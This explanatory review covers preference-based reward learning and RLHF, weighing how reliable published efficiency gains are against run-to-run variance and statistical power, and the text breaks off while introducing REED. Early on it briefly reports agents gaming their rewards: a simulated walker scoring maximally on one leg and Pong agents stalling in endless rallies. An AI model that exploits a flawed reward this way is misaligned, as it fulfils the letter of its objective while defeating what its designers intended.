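# How reliable are the reported gains in preference-based reward learning?

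## What preference-based reward learning is and what its papers claim

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a family of methods for training an AI system on comparisons instead of scores. A person picks the better of two short pieces of the system's behaviour. A neural network learns from many of these choices to assign a number to behaviour, and the system trains to increase that number. The approach suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, such as a robot's backflip or a helpful answer from a chatbot. Developers of large language models also use it, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

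Each comparison takes someone's time, so since 2017 researchers have published many methods that they report need fewer comparisons or produce a better agent from the same number. How much of that progress is reliable depends on details of the training procedure and of how the gains were measured.

### Rewards, returns and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, at each step an agent observes the state $s$ of its environment, takes an action $a$ and receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

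Engineers usually write the reward by hand, and this can go wrong in unforeseen ways. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on its standard benchmark reward, and the agent earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they used 200 human comparisons instead, the agent walked on both legs.

PbRL puts a reward model in place of the hand-written reward: a function, usually a neural network, that training fits to people's preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to deep networks, and most later methods keep their loop:

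1. Act. The agent runs its current policy, and the program stores what happens.
2. Select pairs. The program cuts the stored behaviour into short segments and chooses which pairs to ask about. Each request for a comparison is a query.
3. Label. The labeller prefers one segment, calls a tie, or says that the two defy comparison, in which case the program drops the pair.
4. Fit the reward model, so that its scores agree with the labels collected so far.
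5. Train the policy on those scores. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or soft actor-critic (SAC), treats them as if they came from the environment. Then the loop starts again.

The repetition matters because a better policy reaches situations the reward model has never seen. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start, some agents learned to avoid losing points at the video game Pong but not to score any, producing endless rallies. Some newer methods nevertheless work offline, learning from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour without acting in the environment during training.

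### How a comparison becomes a reward

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model, and $A$ and $B$ for two segments. The model takes the probability that the labeller prefers $A$ to be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)}$$

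Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the odds of a win. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice that the labeller made:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

Here $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$ if the labeller chose $A$, $\mu_A = 0$ and $\mu_B = 1$ if the labeller chose $B$, and both are $1/2$ for a tie.

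For example, a reward model might score the three steps of clip $A$ at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 1.0, and those of clip $B$ at 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, a total of 0. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers $A$ is then $P(A \succ B) = e^1/(e^1 + e^0) = 0.73$. If the labeller prefers $A$, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$, and training slightly raises $A$'s scores and lowers $B$'s. If the labeller prefers $B$, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the scores is reversed and nearly three times as large.

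The formula uses only the totals, so a label shows which clip was better but not which moment made it better. The model has to infer that from many overlapping clips. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every score changes no probability when the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to a mean of zero. They also assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people make mistakes even on obvious pairs, and the plain formula treats such mistakes as nearly impossible. *OPRIDE* (2026), an offline method, keeps the Bradley-Terry model but fits the return of a whole trajectory instead of the reward at each step, which simplifies the theory.

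### Two ways of claiming efficiency

Feedback efficiency is the performance a method reaches with a given number of labelled queries. Researchers mostly measure it on tasks that already have a reward. They hide this true reward from the agent, use a program called a simulated labeller to answer queries based on it, and score the trained agent against it. They can also train a second agent directly on the true reward as a reference point.

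Many of the claims are about how many labels a method needs to match that reference agent. Christiano and colleagues reported nearly matching it with 700 labels on all eight of their simulated robotics tasks. In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues matched it on three locomotion tasks with 1,400. The tasks and the underlying RL algorithm differed between the two papers, and so did the reference agent. The higher count therefore doesn't show that methods got worse, and label counts from different papers can't be read as a trend.

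Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) report in *SURF* that their method matched the reference agent with 400 labels on Window Open, a task for a simulated robot arm, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. They took the 2,500 figure from the PEBBLE paper. When they ran PEBBLE themselves with 400 labels, it fell far short. PEBBLE therefore probably needs between 400 and 2,500 labels, so these figures support at most a sixfold saving.

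Other papers hold the number of labels fixed and compare the agents' performance. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave 10,000 labels each to PEBBLE and to RUNE, their extension of it, on the robot-arm task Sweep Into. PEBBLE reached a final success rate of 0.8 and RUNE reached 1.0. Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net*, used as few as 100 labels on some tasks and found a clear lead over PEBBLE and SURF, though the gaps between the three methods narrowed as the budget rose towards 2,000. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested QPA, their method that selects queries from the agent's recent behaviour, and it beat PEBBLE and SURF on all six of their locomotion tasks.

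Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, made both kinds of claim for their method, REED. Their abstract states that REED does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500, and that it recovers 83% of the reference agent's performance on a four-legged walking task, quadruped-walk, against 38% for the baseline. Their main results table only partly supports these claims. On walker-walk, quadruped-walk and cheetah-run, the better of two REED variants scores 0.66, 0.65 and 0.70 with 50 labels, while PEBBLE scores 0.74, 0.56 and 0.86 with 500. These scores are roughly level, so REED needs far fewer labels if the result holds. But the 0.83 in the quadruped-walk row belongs to another method, Meta-Reward-Net, and REED's score there is 0.65.

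Both kinds of claim come from the same curve of performance against number of labels. With a fixed budget, papers compare the performance reached, and with a fixed target, they compare the number of labels needed to reach it. Where the curve has flattened out, a trivial difference in performance can correspond to a large ratio in labels. Suppose that a baseline reaches 95% of the reference agent's return with 500 labels and 97% with 2,500. If a new method reaches 97% with 500, its paper can report either a gain of two percentage points or a fivefold reduction in labels.

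Counting labels also ignores that some take longer to give than others. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) plots performance against minutes of human time instead, because a comparison takes longer than the sparse labels used by a rival method. Comparisons still performed much better after 20 minutes. Whether further savings matter depends on what else costs money. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues put the labour for 5,000 labels on an Atari game at about $36 and the computing at about $25, and concluded that reducing labelling further already had diminishing returns. Most later papers assume instead that labels are the bottleneck.

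### B-Pref, the common yardstick

Comparing methods across papers requires a shared test. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides one, and *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes it as the first benchmark to evaluate PbRL consistently without expensive human feedback.

B-Pref has four tasks. Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk are locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and Button Press and Sweep Into are robot-arm tasks from a collection named Meta-world. Its main measure is the normalised return:

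$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the PbRL agent}}{\text{average return of an agent trained on the true reward}}$$

A value of 1 means that nothing was lost by learning from comparisons. For the two robot-arm tasks B-Pref uses the success rate instead.

The queries go to six simulated labellers. One always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. Each of the others has a single human failing or habit: it chooses noisily, makes occasional mistakes, skips pairs in which neither segment shows anything good, calls close pairs a tie, or gives more weight to the end of a segment. In the benchmark's first results, PEBBLE and a PPO version of the 2017 method did fairly well when the labels were correct but often poorly when some were wrong.

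Researchers share B-Pref mainly as software. Liang, Liu, Hu, Metcalf and their colleagues all built on its code but chose their own tasks and budgets. Liang's group concentrated on robot arms, while Hu's group included neither of B-Pref's robot-arm tasks. The Liang, Hu and Liu groups used only the perfect labeller for their main results, although B-Pref's designers had called evaluation on that labeller alone unrealistic.

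The measure also differs between papers. B-Pref's main comparison evaluates agents at the end of training, whereas Metcalf and colleagues average the ratio over all of training, so agents that learn faster score higher. For RUNE on Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, Liang and colleagues report a final success rate of 1.0, while Metcalf and colleagues report an average of 0.29. Including the slow early period in the average must explain some of that gap, but we can't tell how much from these two numbers.

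### The main claims

New methods still appear every few months. *UBP2* (2026) uses uncertainty to guide exploration and learns its reward and a model of the environment together from scratch. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) works offline and builds on representations that a network learns without reward. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents VOTP, another offline method. It applies optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching one distribution to another, to video. The gains below are as the authors state them.

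| Method | Source | Idea | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep PbRL, 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Fit a neural reward model to comparisons of short clips while the agent trains | 700 labels nearly match training on the true reward in simulated robotics |
| PEBBLE, 2021 | Lee and colleagues | Explore before asking anything, then reuse old experience under each new reward model | 1,400 labels match training on the true reward in three locomotion tasks |
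| SURF, 2022 | Park and colleagues | Let the reward model label extra pairs where it is confident, and crop clips to multiply the data | 400 labels on Window Open, against 2,500 for PEBBLE |
| RUNE, 2022 | Liang and colleagues | Give the agent a bonus for going where several reward models disagree | Success on Sweep Into of 1.0 instead of 0.8, with 10,000 labels |
| Meta-Reward-Net, 2022 | Liu and colleagues | Tune the reward model also by how well the agent's value estimates predict the labels | Large lead over PEBBLE and SURF when labels are few |
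| QPA, 2023 | Hu and colleagues | Ask about the agent's recent behaviour | Higher returns than PEBBLE and SURF on six locomotion tasks, at equal budgets |
| REED, 2024 | Metcalf and colleagues | Teach the reward model to predict what happens next | 50 labels do the work of 500 |
| UBP2, 2026 | *UBP2* | Explore under uncertainty with a learned model of the environment | First model-based method to learn the reward with no data or models prepared beforehand |
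| Reward-free representations, 2026 | *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* | Fit preferences on top of representations learned without reward | Much less need for human labels |
| VOTP, 2026 | *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Apply optimal transport to video | Average score of 75.5 with human labels, against 78.6 with simulated ones |

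SURF, RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net, QPA and REED in the table are all additions to PEBBLE, not successive improvements on one another, and their gains need not add up. The gains also don't always reappear when another lab tests the methods. When Metcalf and colleagues compared several of them, RUNE averaged 0.46 over ten combinations of task and budget, the same as plain PEBBLE. SURF averaged 0.55, Meta-Reward-Net 0.57 and the better REED variant 0.64. The comparison included a method of their own, so its results also call for some caution.

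### The same claim for language models

For a language model, a query shows two answers to one prompt. *MetaRM* (2024) describes the usual RLHF procedure as two steps. The first trains a reward model on the preferences of many crowd workers, and the second uses reinforcement learning to train the language model against that reward model.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Their starting point is the usual aim of the reinforcement learning step: a high reward, minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model as it was before preference training. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy that achieves this aim best is

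$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives two parts: $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that answer, and $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers share the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model $\pi$ itself:

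$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the earlier cross-entropy loss with the log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the loss on every pair is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss only to 0.63.

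Many variants of DPO have followed, and their papers typically claim a better model from the same preference pairs, which is a claim of feedback efficiency at a fixed budget. But everyday conversation has no true reward and therefore no reference agent to match, so human judges or another language model evaluate the results.

### Real, rightly explained, and true of people

A reported gain may be due to luck, because two runs of the same algorithm can perform very differently when only their random numbers differ. It may also arise because researchers tuned the new method more carefully than the baseline.

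A reported gain may not be due to the stated cause. QPA changes which pairs the labeller sees, but it also changes which experience the agent learns from and how the program augments the labelled clips. A higher return for the whole package therefore doesn't show that a better choice of pairs produced it. More generally, a stronger underlying RL algorithm can raise the return without improving the reward model.

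Even a real and correctly explained gain may not carry over to people, because it can depend on a simulated labeller that reads off the true reward and never errs. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels on their robotics tasks ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. But on one task, with a four-legged robot named Ant, people did better than the simulation, apparently because they had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

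## How much deep reinforcement learning results vary between identical runs

The random seed used to train a deep reinforcement learning agent determines the initial weights of its network, which unfamiliar actions it tries and often where each episode starts. An early lucky action changes the experience that the agent learns from next, so small differences grow, and two runs of the same code can end with very different performance. PbRL methods train their policies with the same algorithms, so their results also vary between runs. Most of the evidence about the size of this variation comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent receives the true reward.

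### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested four widely used algorithms on simulated robots, varying one thing at a time and doing five runs for each setting. Most of their experiments concern implementation and tuning, but one isolates chance. They trained an algorithm named TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and changed only the random seed. Then they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked like the results of two different algorithms, and a standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.0016. This means that a gap at least this large would have a 0.16% probability if there were no real difference between the groups, yet the groups differed only in their seeds.

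That p-value is probably too small, because the test covered all of training and successive points on a learning curve are not independent. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a single split shows that such a gap can happen but not how often it does.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often identical algorithms appear to differ. They first saw such a false difference on HalfCheetah with another algorithm, DDPG, when two groups of five runs of identical code differed with a p-value of 0.031. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested each pair of groups for a difference. With five runs per group, the better of their two tests gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time, and the other did so about 10% of the time. A suitable test therefore keeps false positives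 fairly rare even with five runs per group, but comparing two averages without a test will always show one algorithm ahead, even when the two are identical.

The same problem affects real comparisons. On a walking task, Henderson and colleagues found that the algorithm ACKTR had an average return 44% higher than DDPG's, but the 95% confidence interval for that advantage ran from −81% to +112%. Researchers who reported only the averages could have claimed a large improvement.

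Variation between runs is more misleading when a paper reports only its best few runs, as some papers cited by Henderson and colleagues did. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) explain the resulting bias and show how poorly a single summary score can describe an agent. They trained three algorithms on five Atari video games, with ten seeds each, and had every trained agent play 100 games. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A method with erratic results therefore gains more from this selection than a steady one, even if its true average is lower.

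Averages can also mislead. On the game Q\*bert, the agents trained with the A2C algorithm had a mean score of 2,425, which was one of their least common scores because the scores formed a high and a low cluster. On Breakout, Clary and colleagues report a mean of 209 with a standard error of only 3.2, although the scores covered nearly the full range possible in the first level. The standard error was small because the agents had played so many games. Playing more games with the same ten agents would shrink it further but add no information about how an eleventh training run would perform.

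### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose each method's final return has standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs, the new method's true mean return is higher by $\Delta$, and researchers run each method $n$ times.

1. The average of $n$ runs has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The difference between two such averages has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, so its standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.
2. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. Chance alone produces such a gap 5% of the time.
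3. The observed gap scatters around $\Delta$ in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. To pass the test in 80% of experiments, $\Delta$ must therefore be 0.84 standard errors larger than the threshold.

This gives $\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, and solving for the number of runs gives

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

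The 80% is the statistical power, the chance that the experiment detects a gain of this size if it exists.

Too few runs can hide a real gain as well as produce a false one. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah, with five runs each, and found average returns of 3,523 and 4,905. The gap was 1,382 and the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990, so the average variance was about 1.39 million. The formula gives $15.7 \times 1{,}390{,}000 / 1{,}382^2 \approx 11.4$, which rounds up to 12 runs per variant. Colas and colleagues arrived at 10 because they tested for a difference in one direction only. They calculated that, with five runs, the test had a 51% chance of missing a true gap of that size, and it did miss the gap, with a p-value of 0.1. They then ran each variant ten times and obtained a p-value of 0.0037.

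The number of runs needed to detect a gain is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so detecting half the gain takes four times as many runs. If a PbRL method's normalised return has a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, detecting a gain of 0.10 takes 36 runs per method and detecting a gain of 0.05 takes 142. The same arithmetic applies to language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a requirement of about 99 runs to detect a two-point gain when the standard deviation is five points.

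The formula assumes that researchers know $\sigma$. They usually estimate it from a few runs, and the estimate tends to be too low. In one simulated case, Colas and colleagues found that an unlucky but realistic underestimate from five runs would lead researchers to plan 7 runs instead of the necessary 17. They advise using at least 20 runs to estimate $\sigma$, which is more than most papers use for their final results.

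A later simulation by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, can be used to check the formula. The table shows how often their preferred test detected a true difference when results followed a bell curve.

| True gain, in standard deviations | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | Runs for 80% power, by the formula |
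|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 9% | 19% | 63 |
| 1 | 12% | 27% | 55% | 16 |
| 2 | 37% | 77% | 99% | 4 |

The formula is a little optimistic for large gains, since even five runs fell short of 80% in the last row. The middle row matters more for reading papers, because a gain of one standard deviation is substantial, yet an experiment with five runs per method fails to detect it about three times out of four.

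Low power also inflates the gains that reach statistical significance. With five runs per method, an observed gap typically has to exceed about 1.5 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true gain is half a standard deviation, a significant result will usually overstate it by a factor of about three or more.

### Which tests hold up with few runs

Colas and colleagues compared six tests in the 2019 study. They used bell-shaped, skewed and two-humped distributions, and also 192 real runs each of two algorithms, SAC and TD3, on HalfCheetah. Welch's t-test held up best. It divides the observed gap by its estimated standard error,

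$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N + s_2^2/N}}$$

where $\bar x$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of each method's $N$ runs. It allows the two methods to vary by different amounts, and it demands a larger $t$ when there are few runs.

The alternatives that make fewer assumptions did worse. The bootstrap test estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed runs, and five runs are too few to represent the range of possible results. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs per method. The Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the results, raised many false alarms when one method's results were skewed and the other's were symmetric, and more runs made this worse. Textbooks often recommend this test for data that do not follow a bell curve. The false-alarm rate of Welch's test also reached about 10% with skewed results,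 so the 2019 guide suggests a stricter threshold, such as 1%.

In the real runs, SAC beat TD3 by 0.93 standard deviations. That counts as a strong effect, but the comparison still needed 10 to 15 runs per algorithm. These figures are a rough guide for preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), because PEBBLE and its successors train their policies with SAC.

Testing on several tasks also raises the risk of a false success. If a new method is no better than its baseline on any of six tasks, and researchers test each task at the 5% level, they have a 26% chance of at least one false success. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which further reduces statistical power.

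### Published rankings that changed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough study of how much all this distorted the published record. It uses Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games on which an agent may practise for only two to three hours of play. Research on this benchmark, like PbRL, is about learning from little data, and most of its papers had used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small sets of runs from this pool to see what a paper with three or five runs might have reported.

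Researchers usually summarize results on this benchmark by averaging each game's scores across runs, then taking the median across games. This median varied widely between samples of runs. When Agarwal and colleagues compared one algorithm, SPR, with itself, the medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs in each group. The median was also biased when there were few runs. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, which is more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over another algorithm.

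Some published rankings did not survive:

- Published scores put OTR ahead of DER. With 100 runs, DER appeared to be the better of the two.
- The paper that introduced CURL put it ahead of DER, but its authors had reported the highest of ten evaluations during training. Scored in the same way, DER did far better than CURL's published result. Scored at the end of training, DER was still the better algorithm.
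- SUNRISE also claimed to beat DER. Its authors had picked the best of eight settings separately for each game, and much of the reported gain appeared when Agarwal and colleagues simulated the same selection on DER with a setting that did nothing.

Only the first of these reversals was due to chance in a few runs. The other two came from taking a maximum, which makes ordinary variation look like a gain. Other progress was real, such as SPR's advantage over DER, which was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became clear with more.

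### Interquartile means, bootstrap intervals and the probability of improvement

Few laboratories can do 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed better ways to summarise a small number of them. The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest. For example, the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.72, 0.76, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.88 have a mean of only 0.61 because two runs failed, while their IQM, the average of the middle four, is 0.75. The IQM varies much less than the median from one set of runs to another, so researchers need fewer runs to detect a given gain.

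The interquartile mean (IQM) also hides the two failures. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prefer the mean because someone who needs an algorithm to work every time cares about the lowest scores. Hiding failures is a serious drawback for PbRL, because a reward model that misdirects one run in five might leave the IQM almost unchanged.

A stratified bootstrap interval estimates how much such a summary might change with new runs. A program draws $N$ runs with replacement from the $N$ available for each task, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the IQM of the resampled scores and repeats the procedure many times (50,000 in the Atari study). The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these IQMs. The bootstrap is "stratified" because the program draws separately for each task, which keeps every task's weight the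 same.

This is compatible with the advice against bootstrap tests with few runs, because Colas and colleagues examined one task at a time, while the Atari study pools 26 games. When Agarwal and colleagues checked their intervals against 200 runs of DER, the pooled intervals were reliable from about 10 runs per game and too narrow with three. Intervals for single games needed 20 to 30 runs or more. PbRL papers fall between the single-game and 26-game cases. Five runs on 26 games give 130 scores to draw from, but five runs on B-Pref's four tasks give 20, so the Atari result offers only limited reassurance. Jordan and colleagues compared eight algorithms on fourteen small tasks, using the mean. With equally weighted tasks, the bootstrap intervals became trustworthy only above 100 runs per task.

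The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of method $X$ beats a run of method $Y$ on a randomly chosen task. For each task $m$, with $N$ runs of $X$ and $K$ runs of $Y$, it compares every run of one with every run of the other:

$$p_m = \frac{W_m + \tfrac{1}{2}T_m}{NK}$$

Here $W_m$ is the number of these $NK$ pairings that $X$ wins and $T_m$ is the number of ties. The final figure is the average of $p_m$ over all tasks. If $X$ scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on a task and $Y$ scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, then $X$ wins six of the nine pairings, so $p_m$ is 0.67. A value of 0.5 means no advantage. The measure ignores the size of the gain, so a method that wins every pairing by a tiny margin scores 1.

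Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to results on other benchmarks, mostly using individual runs that the original authors supplied. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, one method had only a 40–50% chance of beating the method it was reported to improve on, and several other reported improvements had a 50–70% chance. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the source of B-Pref's locomotion tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were reported to beat. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that many of these gains were spurious, but "unproven" might be safer, since they also note that overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference.

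### Why preferences should add noise

In PbRL, the reward that the agent pursues varies by chance between runs, whereas a true reward is the same in every run. The reward model starts from its own random weights, so its scores are arbitrary until the first label arrives. If the agent starts to pursue those scores, they influence its behaviour and therefore which clips the labeller sees. The first labels then correct the reward model only for that behaviour, and the corrected model influences which clips the agent produces next. Random draws also decide which pairs become queries and, with some simulated labellers, which answers are wrong.

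Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the first step of this loop. Their agent had to cross a small grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Common ways of initialising a network spread its weights evenly, but the resulting rewards start high on some squares and low on others, in a pattern that changes with the seed. When the initial pattern favoured squares near the goal, the agent did much better than when it favoured other squares, even though training is supposed to correct a bad start. Many early queries also wasted labels by showing the labeller two nearly identical paths.

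As a remedy, Verma and Kambhampati trained the reward model before the first query to give the same constant reward to every state the agent had visited so far. Returns then varied less between runs and were higher than with the standard initialisations. The experiment makes the mechanism plausible, but it was small. It used two grids, a simulated labeller and a version of PEBBLE adapted to simple moves, and each average on the smaller grid came from three runs. By the arithmetic above, three runs are too few to establish that the new initialisation raises the average return unless the gain is very large. They also did not compare the spread with that of agents trained on the true reward, so how much noise preferences add is still unknown.

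The number of runs needed to detect a given gain grows with the variance. If the reward model contributes as much variance as the underlying RL algorithm, a PbRL comparison needs twice as many runs. The increase could be smaller on some tasks, because a smooth learned reward may be easier to optimize than a true reward that arrives only at the goal.

### Practice since 2021, and the cost of more runs

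Researchers have adopted the new summaries more readily than the extra runs. *Position* surveys reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the papers with experiments, 91% relied on performance comparisons, and Jordan and colleagues judge that few researchers have adopted the more rigorous and computationally demanding methods. More recently, *XQCfD* (2026) reports the IQM with bootstrap intervals over 10 runs. *CIG* (2026) does the same over 5 and describes this as the community's accepted way to get statistically significant results. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) draws 50,000 bootstrap samples from 3 runs per game, but three runs allow only ten distinct resamples per game, and resampling cannot show variation that more runs would reveal. These three papers are only examples,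 but they suggest that the reporting of uncertainty has improved more than the amount of data behind it.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, started from a three-run pilot in which an agent with memory beat one without by 17 to 42 percentage points. The study then ran each agent 30 times, replayed every trained agent, and separated the variation between training runs from the randomness of the tests. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task needed about a hundred, because 76% of its variation came from the randomness of the tests. Claims such as "matches the reference agent with 400 labels" are common in PbRL and also depend on crossing a threshold, so they are probably much less stable than the returns behind them.

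The main objection to more runs is the computing they require. The Atari study took 18,200 training runs and roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time, which hardly any research group could devote to one comparison. Jordan and colleagues argue that reliable rankings can require hundreds or thousands of runs per task, and at least 20 to 50 times the usual computing. They conclude that benchmarks alone can't support strong claims, and that researchers should do more small controlled experiments on why a method works. Each added run also helps less than the one before. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. *CRAX* reports ten runs, but describes little benefit beyond five on most tasks. Even so, an uncertainty of 22% is larger than many of the gains that papers claim.

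For PbRL, the objection is weaker when the labeller is simulated than when people do the labelling. A simulated labeller costs almost nothing, and running two methods 36 times on each of four tasks takes 288 runs, a small fraction of the Atari study. Much smaller tasks take even less computing. Reveron-Fonseca completed his first 60 runs in about six and a half hours on a laptop. With human labellers, each extra run of an online method needs its own labels, because the queries come from that run's behaviour. Ten runs with 700 labels each take 7,000 human judgements. Offline methods can reuse one set of labels for every run, but then the variation between runs doesn't include the effect of which pairs people happened to label.

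## Published gains recomputed with their error bars

PbRL papers often print enough numbers for a reader to check whether a gain is larger than the variation between runs. The reader needs to know the number of runs, the spread of their scores, and whether the bracket or shaded band around each average shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Papers differ on which they use, and with ten runs the standard deviation is about three times the standard error.

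### Runs, bands and tests in six papers

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so unlike the standard deviation, it shrinks as researchers add runs.

The papers that introduced PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and REED all show standard deviations, while two others show standard errors. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) presents R2N, which keeps pruning and regrowing the connections in its networks so that they learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents PBRR, which uses preferences to correct a flawed hand-written reward.

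| Method | Runs per condition | Tasks | Band or bracket | Significance test | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 10 | 9 | Standard deviation | None in the main text | 1.3 |
| SURF | 5 | 9 | Standard deviation | None in the main text | 1.8 |
| RUNE | 5 | 7 | Standard deviation | None in the main text | 1.8 |
| REED | 10 | 5, and 4 more from camera images | Standard deviation | None | 1.3 |
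| R2N | 14 when added to PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, otherwise 5 | 5 | Standard error | One-tailed Welch's t-test | 1.1 or 1.8 |
| PBRR | 3 | 4 | Standard error | Results in an appendix | 2.3 |

The last column gives the smallest gap that can be detected reliably, in standard deviations between runs, found by solving the earlier sample-size formula for the gap. In REED's tables, the standard deviation of PEBBLE's normalised return is often near 0.2, so a gain must be about 0.25 to be detected reliably with ten runs, or about 0.35 with five. Many published gains are smaller. B-Pref reports an interquartile mean over ten runs, which does not add any data.

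The PEBBLE and SURF papers show their main results only as learning curves, so a reader would have to measure the plots to get the numbers. The RUNE and REED papers print averages and spreads in tables, which makes their results much easier to check.

### A small gap and a large gap from REED

REED's two variants train the reward model to predict the next state. The distillation variant trains the model to bring its prediction close to the real next state, and the contrastive variant trains it to identify the real next state among a set of candidates.

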